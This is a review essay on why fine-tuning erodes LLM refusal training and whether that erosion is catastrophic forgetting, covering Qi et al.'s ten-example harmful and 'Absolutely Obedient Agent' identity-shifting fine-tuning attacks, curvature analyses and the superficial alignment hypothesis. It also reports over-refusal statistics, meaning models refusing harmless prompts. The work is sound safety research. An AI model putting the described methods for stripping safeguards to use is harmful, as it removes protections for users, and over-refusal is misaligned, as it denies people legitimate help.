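# Is the loss of safety training under further fine-tuning ordinary catastrophic forgetting?

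## Safety training, later fine-tuning and the idea of forgetting

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for working malware. Further training, say to make a model better at coding, often leads it to answer requests it used to refuse, and this can happen even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Here, safety erosion means a fall in a model's trained safe behaviour, mainly refusal of harmful requests, after further training. Psychologists and computer scientists have known since 1989 that a neural network can lose much of its earlier learning when it is trained on something new without the old data, and they call this catastrophic forgetting. Researchers disagree on whether safety erosion is a case of this or has a cause specific to safety training. The answer affects which remedies we should expect to work.

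### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, typically with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, developers set these numbers by training the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting "base" model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

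Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals, and adjust the parameters to make each answer more probable given its prompt. In symbols, they minimise −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y the answer and π the probability the model gives it. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

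A customer who later adapts the model to a task normally uses the supervised loss again, on different data. If that data contains no harmful prompts, the loss does not measure whether the model still refuses them. The customer may update every weight (full fine-tuning) or use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds small low-rank changes.

Most of the experiments measure safety by counting refusals, which are easy to count, although a good reply to a troubling prompt may instead redirect or warn. Some models refuse harmful requests even before post-training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests to three base models before any instruction training. A Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, a Llama model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%, perhaps because developers now filter pre-training text or add safety examples to it. Post-training raised the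 figure for all three. But a released chat model may still refuse little. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the clearly harmful queries in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). A model's score after fine-tuning therefore means little without its score before, and Mistral had less refusal to lose than Llama.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, or ASR. Given a set H of harmful test prompts,

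ASR = (number of prompts in H that the model answers harmfully) / (number of prompts in H).

The word "attack" comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model. In fine-tuning studies, the test prompts are often plain harmful requests.

Another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful, and the choice of judge matters. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts in two ways, by searching for refusal phrases and by using Llama-Guard, a safety classifier. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies, more than one in ten. One reason is that a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. Of 1,800 replies from models fine-tuned with part of the network frozen, 535 matched no refusal phrase but still counted as safe. A drop in refusals is therefore not quite the same as a rise in attack success rate (ASR),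 and ASR figures from different judges or prompt sets do not compare well. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable.

The second measure is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Benchmarks for it, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, use harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. In one OR-Bench example, Llama-3-8B refused to help with a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech.

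ASR alone would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Over-refusal has to be measured separately, because it can't be inferred from harmful compliance. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 open models (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B was strict, wrongly refusing 11.12% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B was lax, with rates of 0.26% and 29.71%. But Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, and Airavata-7B did badly on both, with 40.70% over-refusal and 11.70% harmful compliance.

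The same problem arises when one tries to repair a model. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B on three tasks in sequence and mixed 500 safety examples into the data for each task: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. ASR, averaged over three task orders, ended 51.1 percentage points below the starting model's, but over-refusal on a hard set of harmless prompts rose by 53.4 points. The model had become more reluctant in general, which ASR alone would not have shown.

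### Catastrophic forgetting

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, while using neural networks as models of human memory. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that involve a one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 problems that involve a two, and tested it on both sets after each round. The network learned the twos easily, but after a single round of them it could no longer answer the ones properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets, got much worse in the first rounds.

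A second experiment compared the network with people. In an older study, human subjects had learned one list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same cue words with new partners. People could still recall about half of the first list after practicing the second, but the network recalled almost none of it after the same amount of practice. McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate, overtrained the first list and froze some of the connections, but none of this solved the problem satisfactorily. The network did learn both lists fully when it was trained on them at the same time. McCloskey and Cohen concluded that new learning causes some interference whenever it changes weights that old learning depends on, that more new learning causes more interference, and that the interference becomes catastrophic when training is sequential.

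Roger Ratcliff reported similar results in 1990 with networks built to model recognition memory. One round of new material was enough to cause a large loss. Items learned in groups held up better than items learned singly, though the loss was still large, and extra hidden units did not help. The standard explanation is that the stored items overlap. These networks store each item across many weights, and each weight serves many items, so an update for a new item also alters the old ones.

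Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter had already been working on the general problem, known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. A system that changes easily can learn new things but loses what it learned before, and making it resist change protects the old learning but prevents new learning. A lookup table is an extreme case of stability, since adding an entry leaves the others unchanged, but it cannot generalise. Grossberg and Carpenter's solution, adaptive resonance theory, uses a network that compares each input with its stored categories. If the best match passes a set threshold, the network adjusts that category. Otherwise it leaves that category unchanged and tries others, creating a new one if none fits. Today's language models have no such check, and ordinary fine-tuning can change any weight that isn't frozen.

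Continual learning is the study of how to train one model on a sequence of tasks while keeping what it learned before. Researchers in the field have developed several kinds of remedy for forgetting. Replay mixes examples of the old task into the new training data. Penalty methods penalize changes to weights that mattered to the old task. The best known, elastic weight consolidation (2017), estimates importance with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities change when its parameters move in each direction. Gradient projection compares each update with one computed on stored old examples and removes any part that conflicts. Distillation trains the model to keep reproducing the outputs or internal states of an earlier copy while it learns the new task.

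### The finding of 2023

The dispute over safety began with Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's paid service. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5, so it is an attack success rate (ASR) with a strict threshold.

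Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three kinds of data. The harmful condition used 10, 50 or 100 harmful instructions with compliant answers. The identity-shifting condition used 10 hand-written conversations, with no toxic words, in which the model takes the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and begins its answers to harmless requests with a promise to obey. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these conversations. The benign condition used popular instruction datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which are text only, and LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs text with images.

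| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 5 epochs | 0% → 49.1% | 0% → 72.1% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
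| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data. The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation.)

The harmful condition, which drew the most attention, is weak evidence about forgetting. Fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and for Llama the same ten examples amounted to five weight updates. But these examples teach the reverse of the safety training, so a model that complies afterwards may simply have learned the new behaviour. Much the same is true of the identity-shifting data, which explicitly train the model to obey. Even *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues,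 2025), which regards safety erosion as forgetting, treats harmful data as a separate, additional threat.

The benign rows are puzzling because Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary instruction data, yet refusals fell anyway. The effect was smaller than with harmful data, but the table overstates how much of that gap is due to content, because Qi and colleagues trained Llama on the harmful examples with a higher learning rate and much smaller batches than on the benign sets. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased harmfulness when they trained on Alpaca too. Extra epochs on Alpaca did not reliably increase it, which is hard to reconcile with the 1989 rule that more new learning does more damage. They guessed that an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers. In all the benign runs they broke down by topic, safety declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm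 and political campaigning than for other categories.

They suggested two possible causes for the benign result, catastrophic forgetting of the safety training and a standing tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not choose between them. Elsewhere in the paper, they also concluded from the ten-example attack that current safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Much of the later argument builds on these remarks.

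Both models are now outdated, but the effect also appears in newer ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it in models that take speech and sound as input. These newer models are still small compared with the systems that the leading companies sell, and most of the evidence on either side comes from open models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters.

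### Three positions

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of refusals under further training is the forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen described or needs its own explanation. Alssum and colleagues argue that it is ordinary catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. Other researchers argue that safety training does not last because it changes the model so little, mostly in the first few tokens of a reply. This view has roots in the superficial alignment hypothesis, the hypothesis that post-training mainly selects among abilities the model already has. Guo and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a small, sensitive part of the network near the output, which further training easily disturbs while the model's internal representation of harm survives.

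## The view that safety erosion is ordinary forgetting

On the forgetting view, fine-tuning weakens refusal because refusal depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities. When a customer fine-tunes a chat model on cooking recipes, some of the updates will damage refusal by accident, just as learning the twos addition facts damaged the ones facts in McCloskey and Cohen's network.

Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of safety training to ordinary forgetting. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three benign tasks. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 66.0% after fine-tuning on maths problems, 46.4% after Python code and 6.2% after judging the sentiment of film reviews. Their main evidence is that methods designed to prevent forgetting, especially replay, kept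 ASR much lower. This is suggestive, but replaying refusals trains the model to refuse, so it should help whatever caused the loss.

In an unreviewed 2026 essay, a self-described outsider to both continual learning and AI safety argues that refusals are learned features like any others, and that new training erodes them through the same interference that causes catastrophic forgetting. The claim covers the loss of safe behaviour but not emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after training on narrow flawed data such as insecure code. Apart from an experiment on a toy model, the argument is largely that two research communities are probably studying the same thing because they found similar failures and arrived at similar remedies. This is weak on its own, since one remedy can work against several causes.

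Other papers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" more loosely. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with finding that benign data degrade safety through catastrophic forgetting, but Qi and colleagues offered forgetting only as one of two possible causes. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) applies the term to attacks with small harmful datasets, but notes that the loss is selective because the models keep their general language abilities. The mathematics of forgetting supports the view better, because it does not depend on what the model forgets.

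### A formula for the damage

Let θ be the model's weights after safety training, Δθ the change that later fine-tuning makes to them, and L the loss on the safety data. If the change is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ) ≈ g·Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

The gradient of the safety loss, g, gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The gradient term, g·Δθ, multiplies each slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results. It is positive if fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that increases the safety loss, and negative if the direction decreases it.

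The curvature term, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, accounts for how the slopes change as the weights move. F is the Fisher information matrix, computed on the safety prompts. Strictly, the expansion should use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Fisher matrix is a common substitute because in important cases it equals a standard approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, as *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) explains. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives ½ΔθᵀFΔθ as an approximation to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's old and new output probabilities, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. So the curvature term measures roughly how far fine-tuning has shifted the model's answers to the safety prompts.

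Once safety training has converged, the gradient g is close to zero, because training settles where no small change to the weights lowers the loss further. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, drop the gradient term for an arbitrary first task by the same argument. The curvature term remains, so the damage depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves in those directions.

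Suppose the safety loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and fine-tuning moves the model by 0.1 in the steep direction and by 0.5 in the flat one. The damage is

½ × 100 × 0.1² + ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625

The model moved five times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one, yet the steep movement did 80% of the damage. If the model had moved the same total distance (about 0.51) in only one direction, the damage would have been 0.13 in the flat direction and 13 in the steep one. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on refusals, and a light fine-tune can do a lot of harm.

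This calculation would be the same if L were the loss on French grammar instead of on a safety behaviour. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) reduces forgetting to the same kind of quadratic term, which contains only the displacement of the weights and the curvature of the old loss. This also gives the forgetting view a possible explanation for the selectivity that *Learning to Stay Safe* points out. Refusal may have sharper curvature than general language ability, or the new data may give the model practice in language but none in refusing.

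The first of the derivation's two weak points is the assumption that g is near zero. Developers usually train chat models to be helpful as well as safe, and where the two aims conflict, training settles where their gradients cancel, not where each is zero. Further training on helpfulness alone would then raise the safety loss from the first update, through the gradient term. Erosion would be faster but still ordinary interference, since the same would happen to any two abilities that a model had learned as a compromise.

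The expansion also holds only near the starting point. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far, though they argue that the loss of a very large network tends to be well behaved around its minima. The formula predicts a rise in loss, not in attack success rate. A model can become steadily less sure of a refusal while still refusing, then suddenly start answering.

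### Evidence that curvature matters

A model with billions of weights can move in billions of directions, but only a few of them sharply increase the loss on what it learned earlier. If fine-tuning moved the weights at random, it would mostly miss those directions. Mirzadeh and colleagues give an upper bound on forgetting, which is half the largest curvature of that loss times the squared distance the weights move. They acknowledge that forgetting reaches this bound only if the weights move exactly along the direction of largest curvature, so the bound is probably loose in a large network.

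But *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that updates for a new task concentrate on the steep directions of the old one. Nearly 10% of the update fell on the steepest 0.06% of directions, more than a hundred times what an even spread would give. Random perturbations caused negligible forgetting. The second-order estimate also tracked the actual rise in the old task's loss, especially early in the new training. These experiments covered ordinary continual-learning tasks, so they don't show whether the updates in a typical customer's fine-tune line up with the steep directions of refusal in the same way.

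Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the role of curvature by varying the training settings for small networks on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Some settings, such as dropout and a large initial learning rate that then decays, tend to lead to wide minima, where the loss curves gently. Forgetting of the first task was 1.61 on their measure when they used such settings for both tasks and 19.37 when they used them for neither. It was 4.77 when they used them only for the first task and 12.45 when they used them only for the second. The settings for the first task therefore mattered more than those for the second, as we would expect from the formula.

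*Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) found that forgetting also varied significantly with the choice of second task, which the first task's curvature cannot explain by itself. It also found that a single gradient update was enough to show whether forgetting would occur. Both findings are compatible with the formula, because the new task determines Δθ.

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test on safety in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on a safety task and a capability task, one after the other, in both orders. The capability tasks were three sets of science or common-sense questions. The safety tasks were labelling statements as toxic or not, answering questions designed to expose social bias, and responding gracefully after an unsafe remark in a dialogue. In all nine pairings, the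 model forgot more of the safety task when it learned safety first than it forgot of the capability task when it learned capability first. On average, accuracy on the first task fell by about 18 percentage points for safety and 4 for capability.

Ung and colleagues used the same second-order expansion and estimated the largest curvature after the first task. Two of the three safety tasks, toxicity and bias, had ended in markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks. The dialogue task had not, and the model forgot less of it. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting across the tasks (R² = 0.85). On this evidence, the model forgot the safety tasks more because their minima were sharper, and it would presumably have forgotten a capability with an equally sharp minimum just as badly.

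The result is limited because it covers only six tasks, which differed in format as well as in curvature. The worst loss of toxicity labelling came after training on yes-or-no questions, which left the model at 53% accuracy on a two-way choice. More importantly, none of the safety tasks tested refusal. Ung and colleagues chose a base model because a chat model's refusals could have interfered with their measurements.

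Uneven losses in the two directions also occur in tasks unrelated to safety. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) measured curvature on the way from one image task to another and found that it can be low in one direction and high in the other. It also found that the task orders with the highest total curvature had the lowest average forgetting, which does not fit well with a simple reading of the formula.

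Guo and colleagues report a finding about refusals that fits this view, although they favour a different explanation of safety erosion. They selected the 100 benign examples with the least gradient conflict, meaning those whose updates pointed least in the direction that raises the safety loss. Fine-tuning on these did less damage than fine-tuning on 100 random examples, but still left ASR above 52% in every condition they tried, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that conflict affects how severe the erosion is but is not necessary for it. We would expect this from the formula, since the curvature term can be large when the gradient term is small.

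### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three benign tasks in a row: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They trained with LoRA for three epochs on 5,000 examples per task, and merged the changes into the weights before starting the next task. They ran the tasks in all six orders without any safety data, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) after every task on 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

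| Order of tasks | Llama-3-8B: ASR after each task (5.8% at start) | Mistral-7B: ASR after each task (52.1% at start) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4%, 30.4%, 43.3% | 59.2%, 72.5%, 76.2% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7%, 30.4%, 52.1% | 68.3%, 66.2%, 74.6% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4%, 34.6%, 33.8% | 59.2%, 75.0%, 73.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4%, 22.1%, 27.9% | 65.4%, 62.5%, 62.5% |
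| Summaries, science, code | 28.7%, 38.8%, 24.6% | 68.3%, 75.8%, 67.1% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4%, 22.1%, 19.6% | 65.4%, 72.9%, 57.9% |

Both models ended every sequence less safe than they began. Averaged over the six orders, Llama's ASR rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, and Mistral's from 52.1% to 68.7%. Llama also refused far fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its refusal rate on a hard set of these fell from 72.4% to 12.3%, so it had become less inclined to refuse in general. ASR rose even when the task stayed the same. After Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the models on three batches of code in a row, with 5,000 examples in total, it was 17.5 points higher on Mistral and 22.9 higher on Llama.

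The last task strongly affected the models' final ASR. On Llama, ASR was 10.4% after science questions when they came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. That comparison exaggerates the effect of position, because a model that has just finished its third task also carries the damage from the first two. A fairer comparison is the increase during the science training itself, which was 4.6 points when it came first, and 12.9 and 21.7 points in the two orders where it came last. This gap is smaller but still large. Code lowered ASR in both orders where it came last, on both models, though never back to the starting level. The ranking of last tasks, with science worst and code mildest, held on both models and again when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the Mistral runs with a different random seed.

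We would expect forgetting to produce this kind of recency effect. A network trained on tasks in sequence fits the latest one best, and each new task partly overwrites what the previous ones did to the weights. The formula also shows how the same task can do more damage if it comes later. In the steep direction, where the curvature is 100, a first task that moves the model by 0.1 causes damage of 0.5. If a later task moves it another 0.1 the same way, the total is ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2.0, so the second step adds 1.5, three times as much as the first. It adds more because the model has already left the bottom of the valley, and the gradient of the safety loss is no longer near zero. A later step in the opposite direction would undo the damage, which may be what happened with code.

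The order effects are a weak test, however, because the formula allows a later task to help or hurt depending on its direction, and nobody measured the directions in these runs. Rival explanations can also account for the last dataset having the most influence. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists three: that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, that it depends on sparse regions of the weights, and that models have an "elasticity" which pulls them back towards their pre-training when they train further. Under the first explanation, the last dataset would matter most because it has the most influence on how replies open, and under the second, because it was the last to change the sensitive weights.

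Another result from the same runs counts against the forgetting view more than the order effects support it. ASR rose by 27.7 points on Llama and 16.6 on Mistral, while the models' scores on previously learned tasks fell by an average of at most 2.3 points. The scales are not comparable, so this does not prove that refusal is unusually fragile. But anyone who calls the loss ordinary still has to explain why the models forgot so little else. Sharper curvature for refusal could explain it, but these experiments did not test that.

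### What the view predicts

If safety erosion is ordinary forgetting, even harmless data can cause it by moving the model in directions in which the safety loss rises steeply. Two harmless datasets could then do very different amounts of damage, as Alssum and colleagues found with maths problems and film reviews. Researchers have proposed similarity to the safety data as one reason. Random weight changes of the same size should do little damage. Training on compliant answers to harmful requests should do the most damage per update, because the steep directions are those that change the model's answers to such requests.

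The view also predicts that damage to refusal should grow with the square of the distance the model moves, and that a higher learning rate should make it worse. Ung and colleagues did find more forgetting of the safety tasks when they raised the learning rate for the second task. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives an even sharper acceleration for the early part of training. In that account, fine-tuning at first moves the model at right angles to the directions on which safety depends, but the path then bends towards them. The distance moved in those directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does sixteen times the damage. Whichever rate is right, an ordinary ability with equally sharp curvature should decay just as fast as refusal under the same updates. If it reliably lasted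 longer, that would be evidence against the forgetting view.

Recovery should be quick because retraining on safety data corrects the steep direction first. In the worked example, fine-tuning has moved the model by 0.1 in the steep direction and 0.5 in the flat one, so the gradient of the safety loss is 100 × 0.1 = 10 in the steep direction and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 in the flat one. One update with a learning rate of 0.01 would cancel the whole displacement in the steep direction, cutting the damage from 0.625 to about 0.12, and leave the flat direction almost unchanged. If the new task depends mainly on the flat direction, the model keeps what it has just learned. Ung and colleagues found something similar when they returned to the safety task after the capability task. Retraining on as little as 5% of the original safety data, roughly a hundred examples, nearly restored the old safety performance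 with little loss on the capability task. On this view, quick recovery is not a sign that safety training was superficial.

On this view, any method that keeps the model out of the steep directions should protect refusals, even if it wasn't designed for safety. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) shows that when the second-order approximation is accurate and the model sits at a minimum for each old task, it can avoid all forgetting only if updates follow directions in which the old losses are flat. Such directions should be plentiful, since most directions around a trained network's minimum are nearly flat. Elastic weight consolidation applies this idea most directly. Its penalty is the curvature term, simplified to treat each weight separately. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced the method, likewise says that networks forget because new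 training changes weights that mattered to the old task. Alssum and colleagues found this method less effective than replay at preserving refusals, which is awkward for the view, although the fault may lie in the simplification, which ignores how weights act together.

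## The superficial alignment hypothesis

The forgetting view treats refusal as an ability like any other. The main alternative starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training adds very little to what a model learned in pre-training. The hypothesis could be true without explaining why further fine-tuning erodes safety training. A small change to the model might be easy to undo, but a behaviour that is easy to add can still be hard to remove.

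### The evidence of 2023

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *LIMA*. They used "alignment" to mean post-training in general, including training unrelated to safety. They claimed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model might follow a question with a good answer, the same question again or more questions. On this account, post-training mainly gets it to answer. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough for this.

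They tested this by fine-tuning LLaMa, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples with the ordinary supervised loss and no preference training. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. The workers judged its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

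Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. A handful of examples was enough to make the model refuse some harmful requests, but not reliably.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models' token choices. They had a chat model reply to 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. On average, the base model ranked this token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. By their count, 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three in each of three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Most of these tokens were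 stylistic, such as "Thank" or "However", but refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" were also common. The base and chat models differed most at the start of a reply.

This method can make a large change in behaviour look small, because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's reply so far. Once a reply begins with "I cannot", a base model will predict much of the rest of the refusal. Changing a few tokens can therefore turn a harmful answer into a refusal.

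Lin and colleagues also got base models to act as assistants without any fine-tuning, using a system prompt and as few as three example exchanges. On their own benchmark of 1,000 instructions, the prompted models matched or beat the fine-tuned chat models Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

Both studies are now dated. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 750,000 tokens, whereas the developers of SmolLM3, a small open model from 2025, used 37.5 billion tokens in post-training, not counting repeats, or about 50,000 times as many. A small amount of post-training can achieve a lot, but it doesn't follow that post-training on SmolLM3's scale achieves little.

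### The objection from reasoning

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) object that the early tests mostly rewarded style. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the maths test problems and the maths model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24%. On questions that require combining several facts, the judge did favour the more accurate model. Preference scores, which supplied most of the evidence in *LIMA*, are therefore an unreliable measure of ability.

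They also varied the number of training examples for base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, on maths, coding, instruction following and questions that combine facts. Performance P rose with the number of examples D as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each case. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. On maths and fact-combining questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training data grew.

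The last experiment used 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pre-training. When the base model was fine-tuned on these events, it answered 65% of direct questions and 37% of questions that required a further step. A model that was first trained on multi-step questions, with no information about the events, and then fine-tuned on the events reached 81% and 55%. The earlier post-training had made the model better at absorbing and using new facts, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

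These results refute the claim that a few examples bring out everything a model can do. It is less clear from them whether post-training creates abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that a model may only have learned to apply its existing reasoning more effectively, and they found that the better base model stayed ahead no matter how much data they added. They tested only supervised fine-tuning.

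### Measuring superficiality by program length

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame the dispute on words like "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the original hypothesis left undefined. They propose to measure instead how much information it takes to make a model good at a task. A task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

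C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

The complexity given a model, C(T_δ | θ), is the same minimum length, except that programs can use the model's weights θ without counting them towards their length. A program that solved school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English. With access to a language model, it might need only a few lines of code and a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that access to a pre-trained model lets short programs solve many complex and useful tasks.

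No algorithm can compute this minimum in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built actual programs, whose lengths are upper bounds on it. Some programs put a prompt with a few examples in front of each question. Others contained a compressed training set and fine-tuned the model on it before answering. The longest contained trained LoRA weights or a complete set of new weights. Each program's length included the Python script and any data or weights it loaded, but not standard software libraries.

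They tested school maths (GSM8K), translation from English to French (FLORES-200) and instructions with checkable rules, such as writing only in lower case (IFEval). The models were pre-trained checkpoints of SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. Before any adaptation, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo3's maths score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3's translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. The best results on the instruction task needed slightly over 1.25 megabytes.

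Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints from before and after post-training for only two models, SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo3. The pre-trained SmolLM3 could reach 58.4% on maths, but its performance levelled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. The pre-trained Olmo3 needed about 0.6 megabytes for its best maths score and 3.1 megabytes for its best instruction score. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits did little better. They conclude that the program needed is less than a kilobyte, although 10,000 bits is slightly more than that. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following.

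This drop does not mean that post-training itself fits into a kilobyte, because the second measurement gives the program free use of the post-trained weights, which already contain whatever post-training added. SmolLM3's post-training data came to about 150 gigabytes and included training material for both tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this material may explain part of the drop. The better evidence for superficiality is that programs of a few hundred bytes worked so well on models that had only been pre-trained.

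The definition also gives the hypothesis's defenders a reply to Raghavendra and colleagues. It includes a target score, so a short program may produce most of the improvement even if the last few points require far more information, which is compatible with a power law. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how long a "short" program may be or how low a "high" score may be, so it is hard to say what would refute their version. Raghavendra and colleagues could accept that pre-training makes many tasks much easier and still deny that post-training is mostly about style.

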